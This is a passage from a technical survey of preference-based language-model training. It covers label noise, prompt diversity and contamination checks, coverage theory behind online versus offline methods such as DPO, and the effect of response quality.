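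Pan and colleagues' method ignores labels that conflict with those of similar responses. With 20% of labels flipped, it reduced the reward model's squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF by 36%. The trained policy improved less, with its safety score on the HarmBench benchmark rising from 0.727 to 0.745. Experiments on noisy labels should therefore report the performance of both the reward model and the policy.

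### How noise changes the order of algorithms

Random flips in the final evaluation pull every win rate towards 50% by the same factor, so they can hide a difference between algorithms but will not reverse it on average. Noise in the training labels can change the ranking, because algorithms respond to it differently. Yeh and Li trained eight offline algorithms on HelpSteer2 before and after removing the pairs that the six reward models had rejected. CPO had the highest average score before cleaning and the lowest after it. But GPT-4o rated the responses of the CPO model trained on cleaned data as at least as good as the original model's on about 70% of prompts, so the reversal may depend on the gold model. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO came first before and after cleaning.

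Online algorithms can also waste labels because they choose their own pairs. An algorithm might choose pairs where its predicted preference is close to 50%. The prediction may be near 50% because the algorithm has too little data, in which case a label will help, or because it has correctly learned that people are evenly split. A pair that divides people 55 to 45 needs about 380 labels to show which response more people prefer, so an algorithm that keeps choosing such pairs can waste most of its labels. An ensemble of reward models can help distinguish these cases. More labels will help if half of its members predict 90% and half predict 10%, but probably won't if all predict 50%.

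Simulated labels can hide disagreement between annotators. A gold model fitted to majority labels may be confident about pairs on which real annotators would disagree, as Zhang and colleagues' reward models were. The simulation then contains too few near-ties, which makes uncertainty-seeking algorithms look better than they would with people.

The standard robustness test, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), swaps the labels on a fixed share of pairs chosen at random. It doesn't reveal the problem because real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. For example, if annotators get 5% of casual questions and 35% of coding questions wrong, and a dataset has equal numbers of each, an algorithm that picks prompts at random faces an error rate of 20%. An algorithm that is unsure about code and sends only coding questions faces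 35%, so by the arithmetic above each of its labels is worth about a quarter as much as the first algorithm's. If the experimenter instead flips 20% of labels at random, both algorithms face the same error rate, and the test doesn't show the second one's disadvantage.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses a more realistic test. It scores the responses in HH-RLHF with a trained reward model and flips labels more often when the two scores are close, while keeping the overall flip rate at 20% or 40%. This models errors on near-ties, but not errors on the types of prompt that annotators find difficult. An experimenter can add those errors by setting a separate flip rate for each type of prompt.

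Differences between algorithms disappear at very high noise levels. In simulated robot tasks, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that its method's advantage shrank as the share of flipped labels approached 50%. Human labels for two robotic-hand tasks contradicted the simulator's built-in reward 55% and 60% of the time. The paper treats this as noise, but people may have judged the movements by a different standard.

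The best way to set realistic flip rates is to measure them on responses from the policy that the experiment will train. Two people could label the same 300 pairs of responses, and one of them could label the pairs again a week later. This takes 900 labels and measures agreement with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Comparing how often that person contradicts their own earlier labels with how often the two people disagree gives a rough idea of how much of the noise is inconsistency and how much is taste. If the pairs include enough of each type of prompt, the experimenter can also see which types have the noisiest labels and give the simulated oracle the same pattern.

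## Checking the range of prompts

An online experiment can discard a dataset's responses and labels, but it keeps the prompts, which define the task used to compare algorithms. A win rate is an average over test prompts, so it depends on their mix. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of all others. A wins overall if coding prompts make up more than a third of the test set, and B wins if they make up less. Both results are correct, but each applies only to requests with a similar mix.

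The number of prompts is a poor measure of variety, because 10,000 requests to summarise forum posts may be less varied than 500 questions about law, cooking and Python. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found that adding prompts helped less than adding responses, and attributes this to redundant prompts. Its proposed measure multiplies the number of prompts by a uniqueness ratio, then gives each further prompt less weight. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found the opposite when training reward models on mathematics. For a training set of fixed size, many questions with a few solutions each worked better than fewer questions with many solutions. This may be because the maths questions repeated each other less than the chat prompts did.

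### Measuring variety

| Measure | How to get it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate rate | Count prompts that share long runs of words with another prompt | Paraphrases |
| Topic shares | Have a language model sort the prompts into about a dozen categories | Variety within a category |
| Embedding spread | Compute distances or a Vendi score from embeddings | Rare prompts |
| Difficulty | Have a language model rate each prompt, or compare the scores of several responses | Why a prompt is difficult |
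| Language | Run a language detector | Whether the oracle judges well in that language |
| Number of turns | Count the user's messages | Who wrote the earlier replies |

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct prompts a set effectively contains. As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains, one builds a matrix of the similarities between all $n$ prompts and scales it so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The score is then

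$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score ranges from 1, when all the prompts are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. A set with 50 copies each of two unrelated prompts scores 2.

Measures simpler than the Vendi score can miss large differences. For example, if 100 prompts consist of ten unrelated questions, each repeated ten times, their average cosine distance is 0.91, close to the 1.0 of 100 unrelated prompts, but their Vendi score is 10 instead of 100. The distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour is zero, which does reveal the copying. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) draws the same distinction between measures of pairwise or local separation and measures of a dataset's overall structure, such as the Vendi score. It makes sense to report one measure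 of each kind.

Rare prompts barely affect the Vendi score. For 99 copies of one prompt and one unrelated prompt, the score is only 1.06. It also depends on the embedding model, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares scores only when they were computed with the same model. The samples being compared should also be the same size, because the score cannot exceed the number of prompts. The software package *emb-diversity* (2026) computes the Vendi score and many of the distance measures.

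For an online experiment, the most useful measure of a prompt's difficulty is how much the policy's own responses to it differ in quality. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) gives "Are you an AI assistant?" as an example of a prompt whose responses are nearly all equally good, so a model learns little from comparing them. An experimenter can find such prompts by sampling eight responses to each prompt from the starting policy and scoring the responses with the oracle. A language model's difficulty rating can't replace this sampling, because a prompt can also be so hard that all eight responses are equally bad.

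Prompt length is a poor measure of the number of turns. Cui and colleagues report an average prompt length of 185.7 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data, which consists largely of conversations, and 185.1 tokens in UltraFeedback, which consists largely of single instructions.

### Tasks and difficulty in five datasets

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) annotated five datasets used for DPO: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, TuluDPO (the preference data behind the Tülu 3 models), a general-purpose mixture called ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs. They used the Magpie framework, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labeling each example. The model sorted the prompts into 12 task categories, then rated their difficulty from "very easy" to "very hard" and their input quality (how clear and complete they were) from "very poor" to "excellent".

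Requests for information were the largest category in all four general datasets, at 51% of HelpSteer, 49% of UltraFeedback, 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Maths came second overall, with 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning made up 2% to 6% each. The judge rated most prompts as medium or hard, and rated more than 75% as good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer, where 35% were average or worse. The figures for TuluDPO are uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists requests for information at 48.6% and maths at 5.3%.

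An experiment on any of the general datasets therefore mostly compares algorithms on explanations and factual questions. If brainstorming makes up 4% of 1,000 test prompts, the win rate for brainstorming is based on only 40 comparisons and has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. An experimenter who cares about a small category has to add more prompts to it.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a smaller mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. Their first version kept examples with good or excellent prompts that were harder than "very easy", if a reward model agreed with the label and gave the preferred response a fairly high score. They also removed duplicates. This version did worse on coding and on following precise instructions, so they added 17,000 maths and coding examples. Finally, they added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning examples with prompts of only average quality.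 The table shows average scores across 14 benchmarks after DPO training.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | About 271,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more maths and coding | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With more information seeking and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version also beat all five original datasets on six other models. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the first version's weaknesses partly to the share of information-seeking prompts falling from 48.6% to 28.5%. Filtering by quality can change the mix of tasks, but their published shares are hard to trust because they imply that the last step added about 11,000 information-seeking examples, when it added only 3,000 examples in total.

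UltraMix is good evidence that a dataset's size does not reliably predict its value for offline training. It is weaker evidence about prompts, because the filters also selected responses and labels, which an online experiment would discard. UltraMix's prompts may therefore not be the best ones for comparing online algorithms.

### The claims that users make

Prompts on the same topic can differ in what the user believes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* used a language model to sort the claims in users' messages by type. The table shows how many of the examples with at least one claim contained each type. Many contained more than one type.

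| Type of claim | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 86.4% | 59.4% | 91.7% |
| Morals and relationships | 18.1% | 30.2% | 12.6% |
| The user's own actions or work | 63.9% | 69.4% | 47.9% |
| The user's view of themselves | 9.8% | 37.0% | 13.3% |
| The nature of AI | 8.9% | 2.8% | 6.2% |

HH-RLHF had a larger share of valid claims than Arena, and Arena had more false claims and more users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. These differences can affect which algorithm wins, because people's preference for agreement depends on the claim. The study measured this preference as how often the preferred response was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable. In Arena, the result was +21.8 percentage points for valid claims by users who seemed closed to disagreement, and −3.5 points for false claims by users who seemed open to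 it. If an oracle learned these preferences, an algorithm that produced a more agreeable policy would gain on the first kind of prompt and lose slightly on the second.

Matching the mix of prompts would not make the datasets interchangeable. For false claims about morals and relationships, the preference for agreement was +23.4 points in Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The datasets also had different labellers and instructions. Language probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because Community Alignment's overall preference for agreement was close to zero across all languages (+1.5 points) and in English alone (+0.7 points).

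### When choosing prompts helps

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved that randomly choosing which prompts to label can fail badly when one prompt is unlike the rest.

Their example has $N$ prompts with two responses each. The reward is a weighted sum of two features of the response, and the algorithm has to learn the weights. Write $z$ for the features of the better response minus those of the worse one:

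- For every ordinary prompt, $z = (1, 0)$.
- For the one odd prompt, $z = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$.
- The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, so the better response leads by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

An algorithm trained only on ordinary prompts learns nothing about the second feature. If all of its labels favour the better response, it fits the weights $(\alpha, 0)$. These are correct for ordinary prompts, but they give the better response to the odd prompt a predicted lead of $-\alpha/2$, so the algorithm picks the wrong one. Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, which makes label errors rare. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, choosing prompts at random fails in this way about 98% of the time.

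The loss in this theorem is the worst loss on any single prompt. In this example, the loss in reward is about 9.2 on the odd prompt but averages only 0.0009 over all 10,000 prompts, which is too small for an ordinary win rate to detect. The result matters most when rare prompts are important, as they can be for safety. It also applies only when there are far fewer labels than prompts, since an algorithm that can label every prompt doesn't need to choose which ones to label.

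Their own algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), labels the prompt and pair of responses with the greatest uncertainty:

$$b_t(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H_t^{-1} z}, \qquad H_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} \sigma'(z_s^\top \hat\theta_t)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

The matrix $H_t$ records which combinations of features earlier labels have covered, $\hat\theta_t$ is the current estimate of the weights, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. One label on an ordinary prompt reduces the uncertainty about the first feature. The odd prompt then has the highest uncertainty, so APO chooses it by the second query at the latest. Das and colleagues proved that APO's worst loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ labels. The proof assumes fixed, known features, which a reward model that keeps updating its whole network does not have.

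The benefit depends on the prompt set. As a rougher example, suppose a reward model needs 50 labels to learn a topic, and labels on one topic don't help with another.

| Prompt set | Labels needed, random choice | Labels needed, selective choice |
|---|---|---|
| One unfamiliar topic | 50 | 50 |
| Ten equally common topics, all unfamiliar | About 500 | 500 |
| Ten equally common topics, nine already learned | About 500 | 50 |

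Selection saves almost no labels when the prompts are alike or when they are varied but equally unfamiliar, so a high Vendi score does not guarantee a benefit. The saving is large only when a small share of the prompts accounts for most of the uncertainty. An experimenter can check this before the main run by training a small ensemble of reward models and measuring how much they disagree on each prompt. A selective algorithm could save many labels if the top 10% of prompts account for half of the total disagreement, but few if they account for only 12%.

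If learning the tenth topic raises the win rate on that topic from 50% to 70%, the overall win rate rises by only 2 percentage points.

Das and colleagues also tested APO on recorded pairs. On film reviews, where a classifier supplied the preferences, a reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On single-turn prompts from HH-RLHF, the policy trained with APO beat the one trained on random pairs 60% to 40%. To show the value of careful selection, they had deliberately included extra near-ties in that training set. Pairs with a reward gap between −1 and 1 made up 56% of it, compared with about 43% of the pairs available, so the advantage might be smaller on an ordinary sample. APO also chose whole pairs, so the test does not isolate the benefit of choosing prompts.

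Duplicate prompts can hurt an algorithm that selects uncertain pairs more than one that samples at random. The practical version of APO calculates uncertainty once per batch and takes the most uncertain pairs. If the most uncertain prompt appears 20 times with similar responses, all 20 copies can enter the same batch, even though one label would have removed most of the uncertainty.

### Duplicates and leaked test questions

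Duplicate prompts are more harmful when they appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose that 20% of the test prompts also appear in training. Algorithm A has a win rate of 70% on these and 55% on new prompts, while B has 60% and 56%. A leads overall by 58.0% to 56.8%, although B does better on new prompts.

A random split of a preference dataset almost guarantees this problem. HH-RLHF has about four comparisons per conversation. If an experimenter randomly puts 80% of comparisons in the training set, 99% of test comparisons will share a conversation with at least one training comparison. The remedy is to split by conversation, or by prompt in UltraFeedback, and to keep near-duplicates in the same split.

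*Tülu 3* (2024) describes a method for finding benchmark questions in training data that works equally well for test prompts. A token in a test question counts as matched if it belongs to a sequence of eight tokens that also appears in a training prompt. The question overlaps with that prompt if more than half of its tokens match. The team considered a training set contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of a benchmark's questions, or more than 10 questions out of 500. They also tried embeddings, but found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. Sequence matching also caught maths problems in which only the numbers had changed.

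Long writing prompts need a stricter matching rule because they share so many stock phrases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed a prompt if it matched a test prompt exactly, or if the two shared both a run of words and a specific detail, such as a title or name. After deduplication, this rule eliminated only 27 of 12,999 prompts.

Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback to include every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Lambert's textbook lists this among the overlaps that the Tülu 3 team found. The team's cleaned version has 41,635 prompts instead of 63,967, but most of the removed prompts were ShareGPT conversations, which the team dropped because of doubts about their legal status. Anyone who trains on the original prompts should leave TruthfulQA out of the evaluation.

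The overlap also affects how to read the UltraMix results, unless Djuhera and colleagues started from a copy of UltraFeedback without those questions. The first version of UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 0.20 points on the Llama model, but it gained 4.67 points on TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, its average would be 53.60, below TuluDPO's 53.74. The final version would still lead by about 1.7 points.

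Leakage can make an oracle look better too. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 800 RewardBench prompts match prompts in Preference 700K, the preference data that Dong and colleagues assembled. Their oracles' RewardBench scores may therefore be somewhat inflated, although matching prompts may not have the same responses. Counting only the training prompts removed would overstate how completely the Skywork dataset was cleaned. Cleaning cut its matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell only from 673 to 460.

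### Public and private prompts

*AERO* uses UltraFeedback's public prompts, while *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses a private set. With public prompts, other researchers can rerun a comparison, search for duplicates and test a new algorithm on the same task. But the starting policy or the oracle may already have been trained on them.

Private prompts can be broader and closer to what people really ask, and prompts from real users do seem to help. When the Tülu 3 team removed WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, from the supervised fine-tuning data for their 8-billion-parameter model, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 12.4 to 7.5, while its average across all benchmarks fell only from 60.1 to 58.9. But real prompts can also overlap with benchmarks, because people paste benchmark questions into chatbots. The team removed 5.4% of the WildChat data they used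 because it overlapped with safety tests.

When an algorithm wins on private prompts, outsiders cannot tell whether it is better or the prompts happened to suit it. Researchers who cannot release their prompts can still publish the topic shares, near-duplicate rate, languages, number of turns and Vendi score, along with the name of the embedding model. They can also repeat the comparison on a public set. If the algorithm's lead is much smaller there, the published statistics may help explain why.

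## Checking which responses the data cover

Two datasets can share every prompt and still contain very different responses. Coverage compares two probabilities for the same response: the policy's, $\pi(y \mid x)$, and that of the source that produced the dataset, $\mu(y \mid x)$. The dataset covers the policy with constant $C$ if, for every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

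When $C$ is small, responses that the policy often produces are also fairly common in the data. If the policy can produce a response that the source of the data cannot, no finite $C$ exists.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the dataset's source produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the third is the best. About 40 of 1,000 pairs will contain the third response. A policy that always gives the third response is 1/0.02, or 50, times as likely to produce it as the source is.

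### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use two versions of this condition to separate offline methods from online ones. They assume that the starting policy wrote the dataset's responses, so $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Global coverage requires one constant that works for every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

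Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the starting policy:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon} \quad \text{for all } \pi \text{ with } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$$

In the example, the global constant is 50. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.5 can give the third response at most about 27% of the time, so the local constant is about 14.

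The constant limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error on the dataset's responses is 0.01, and all of it comes from the third response. The squared error on that response is then 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. For a policy that always gives the third response, the average squared error is 0.5, or 50 times the error measured on the data. For the policy that gives it 27% of the time, the average is about 0.14, or 14 times the measured error.

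### Why DPO needs global coverage

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each recorded pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the starting policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, so the third is missing from the data. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same DPO loss as one with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. Training on these data could therefore end at the second policy, even if the third response is terrible.

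The KL penalty does not prevent this, because DPO measures movement away from the starting policy only on recorded responses. The second policy's true KL divergence from the starting policy is infinite, since the starting policy gives the third response zero probability. The second policy therefore scores minus infinity on the usual objective, reward minus the KL penalty.

Song and colleagues show that DPO can still fail when the policy is well trained. They assume that the reward implied by the DPO policy is accurate on the recorded responses in absolute terms, which is more than comparisons can establish. If both recorded responses have a true reward of 0, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the implied reward is too low by only 0.01, the policy gives them a total probability of 90.5%. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, and the KL divergence is again infinite. They prove a similar result for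 IPO.

Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence is large instead of infinite. If the starting policy gave the third response a probability of $10^{-20}$, the policy that writes it 90% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 41 from the starting policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be 4.1, which is more than any possible gain if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

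With global coverage, DPO's score falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$ is the mean squared error of DPO's implied reward on the data.

### Why online training can manage with local coverage

The online method in this theorem fits a reward model to the recorded pairs, then trains the policy on its own responses. It collects no new labels, so it is online sampling, not online labelling. The argument has four steps:

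1. The reward model's scores all lie between $-R'$ and $R'$.
2. The trained policy scores at least as well as the starting policy on reward minus the KL penalty. The starting policy pays no penalty, and the trained policy's average reward can be at most $2R'$ higher, so its KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$.
3. Local coverage at that divergence limits the probability ratio for every response to $C_\varepsilon$.
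4. The reward model's errors on the policy's own responses are therefore at most $C_\varepsilon$ times as large, in mean square, as its errors on the data. The policy's score falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the mean squared error on the data.

DPO fails at the first step because its implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, has no upper limit when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can be arbitrarily small. The online method needs a limit just as much, since it would fail in the same way if the reward model could give the third response an infinite score. Song and colleagues consider a limit realistic because engineers routinely clip or normalise rewards during training.

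The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, that the reward model is accurate on average on the data, and that training finds the policy that maximises the objective. The last assumption is strong for a large network.

Local coverage is a weaker requirement than global coverage, but not always by much. With $R' = 1$, a KL limit of 0.5 corresponds to $\beta = 4$, far above the values people use. At $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 20, while the policy that always gives the third response has a KL divergence of only 3.9. The limit then excludes no policy, and the local constant is 50, the same as the global one. Even under a small KL limit, the ratio can be large for rare responses. If a response had a starting probability of one in a million, a policy within a KL divergence of 0.5 could still have a ratio of about 50,000. The theorem shows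 that the online guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but not how large the difference will be in an experiment.

Song and colleagues tested part of the explanation with their own method, HyPO, which trains on recorded pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on unlabelled responses generated by the policy. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69, averaged over three seeds. HyPO's win rate was still lower than published results for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Measuring the penalty on recorded responses instead of the policy's own therefore seems to explain only part of DPO's disadvantage.

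### Training offline on an online run's data

Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage explains the advantage they had found for online training. Their four datasets were OpenAI's summaries, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and Arena votes. Each policy and proxy preference model had 770 million parameters, and each gold model had 11 billion.

Before any preference training, they fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses from every pair, pooled across the four datasets. This made the recorded responses fairly typical of what the policy would write, which should have helped the offline method. They then trained online and offline policies with the IPO loss and measured each one's win rate on 2,048 prompts against a baseline policy trained directly on the gold model's preferences. Online training generally had the higher win rate at equal KL divergence, and it reached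 a higher peak win rate on all four datasets.

One experiment tested whether the online policy did better only because it had seen better responses. A new policy was trained offline on the shuffled pairs from an online run (4,000 batches of 32, with the proxy model's labels). On three of the datasets, the new policy still fell well short of the online policy.

Arena was the exception. There, training on the shuffled data came much closer to the online result, so having the right responses may have been nearly enough. Further tests showed that the importance of order depends on the set-up:

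- A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped once the order was sufficiently mixed. Responses from a slightly outdated policy are apparently good enough, which is reassuring for algorithms that collect labels in batches.
- When they replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winning response of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.
- With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of the three tasks they tested. The gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed more slowly.

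Another experiment varied which policy generated the offline responses. When the final online policy generated both responses in each pair, offline training barely improved on the starting policy, even though the responses had a very high win rate. Pairing a response from step 800 with one from step 4,000 gave more contrast but did not help much. Results were better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

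### Reconciling the theorem with the experiment

Song and colleagues' theorem and the shuffled-data test address different questions, although the theorem seems to show that coverage explains the online advantage and the test seems to show that it does not. The theorem concerns which data are enough for a guarantee. The test uses the same data and changes only their order, which does not appear in the theorem.

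The theorem also assumes a policy that already fits the data well, but Tang and colleagues' offline policies, used as classifiers, agreed with the gold model on only about 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs. Wide coverage guarantees little when the error on the data is that large. The saved run also lacked global coverage, because it contained only responses that one series of policies was likely to write. The narrower gap for larger policies is consistent with poor fit as an explanation, since larger networks usually fit their training data better, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

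Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, add what the earlier theorem lacks, an account of how coverage changes during training. They study a version of DPO that collects a new batch of labelled on-policy responses each round. The first batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the second batch contains more of the responses that matter and gives a more accurate update. For an error of $\epsilon$ in the policy's parameters, the number of labels needed grows roughly as

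$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\Big)$$

where $R$ is the largest possible distance between the starting and target parameters. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, the offline method needs about 1,000,000 labels and the on-policy method about 39,000. The offline figure is a lower bound for the hardest cases, and it applies to any method that learns only from the starting policy's responses. If another model wrote the data, $C$ has to describe that model's coverage instead.

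This theory doesn't explain the shuffled-data test either. It assumes a simple policy class in which each round of training finds the exact minimum of the loss, so the order of pairs within a round doesn't matter. It also predicts that offline training on the final policy's responses should work well, since those cover the target best, but Tang and colleagues found that this worked badly. The most likely remaining explanation is that a large network trained for a limited number of steps learns more from pairs close to the responses it currently generates.

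An online algorithm may therefore beat DPO because it found better responses or because it received ordinary ones in a more useful order. Experimenters can distinguish between these explanations by repeating the shuffled-data test. This requires one more training run but no new labeling, because the saved run already includes the labels.

### How poor coverage biases a comparison

A reward model fitted to old responses becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them. Tang and colleagues measured this at ten points during an online run, using 64 pairs each time, and found that agreement between the proxy and gold models kept falling. Part of the fall may instead occur because two responses from a well-trained policy can be closer in quality and so harder to rank.

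More data of the same kind would not necessarily fix the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model of limited size cannot match human preferences for all responses. Training it on unlimited data would give the best fit for the responses in the dataset, which is usually not the best fit for the responses the policy now writes.

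If the proxy has become inaccurate, the algorithm has a real weakness that the comparison should reveal, but if the gold model has become inaccurate, the experiment itself is flawed.

An inaccurate gold model tends to penalise the algorithms that explore furthest. Suppose it mislabels 25% of pairs close to the recorded responses and 40% of pairs far from them. A cautious algorithm mostly gets labels for close pairs. An algorithm that explores widely gets more labels for distant pairs, and by the earlier arithmetic for noisy labels it needs about six times as many of these to learn the same thing. It could lose the comparison even if it would have won with human labels. The effect of systematic errors is less predictable. A gold model that scores unfamiliar responses too low penalises the exploring algorithm again when it evaluates the final policies, while one that scores them too high inflates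 that algorithm's result.

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the proxy without new labels, by giving more weight to recorded pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

For the policy that gives the third response 27% of the time in the three-response example, a pair of the first and third responses gets a weight of about 10, and a pair of the first and second gets 0.55.

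Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model this way between rounds of PPO. On OpenAI's summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter model, three rounds raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%. The weights probably don't account for most of this gain, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which turns a weight of 10 into 1.002. They had also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous round's policy instead of the starting policy. In a separate test with one seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

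The correction also requires the probability that the original source assigned to each response. An experimenter who generates the dataset from a known starting policy has these probabilities, but UltraFeedback and Arena combine responses from many models, some of them private. For those datasets, collecting new labels is more practical. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes an intermediate option, which trains the reward model further on the policy's responses, using the reward model's own scores to sort them into good and bad examples. Because this adds no new human judgements, it may also reinforce the reward model's existing mistakes.

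Drift does not always make a reward model unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a language-model judge while a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained against it. The tasks had known answers, so all 25,600 responses in each run could be checked. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, so the policy never learned to inflate its scores. Questions with a correct answer are an easier case than open-ended requests, and 100 steps may not have changed the policy much.

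### Response quality and on-policy data

Coverage concerns how often a response appears, but an offline method also depends on whether the good responses appear as winners. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises DPO's loss when the winning and losing responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

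At the DPO optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, a response that wins twice as often as it loses has its probability multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, relative to one that wins and loses equally often. A response that appears only three times and happens to win twice gets the same boost. Training usually stops well before it reaches this optimum, but the formula shows why DPO is risky when the data contain few comparisons for a response.

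They also prove that a step of DPO training leaves a good response's probability unchanged if the response cannot appear in the data. This is a useful warning, but it can't be exactly true of a language model, because training on one response also changes the probabilities of others. Tang and colleagues found that even the preferred responses in the data became less likely during training, so some of that probability must have gone to responses outside the data. Song and colleagues give an example in which such a shift helps. Three responses lie along a line in the model's features, and the data compare only the first two. Learning that the second is better than the first also raises the probability of the third, which is better still. An offline method can therefore find good responses that the data lack, if quality happens to keep rising in the same direction in the model's features.

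Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO to measure the effect of response quality. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, used a reward model to rank five responses to each, and varied which two responses they paired. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Winning response | Losing response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
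| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 |

Replacing the winner with a worse response lowered the score by up to 10.7 points, while replacing the loser with a better one lowered it by at most 2.9. In another test, keeping the winners the same but nearly halving the reward gap lowered the score only from 33.0 to 31.6.

This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, whose high-quality data barely helped. The difference may be distance from the starting policy. Tang and colleagues' best responses came from a policy that had moved far from the starting policy, and both responses in each pair were about equally good. The model in the newer study was also ten times larger, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that larger models depend less on on-policy data. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied quality and distance separately at several model sizes.

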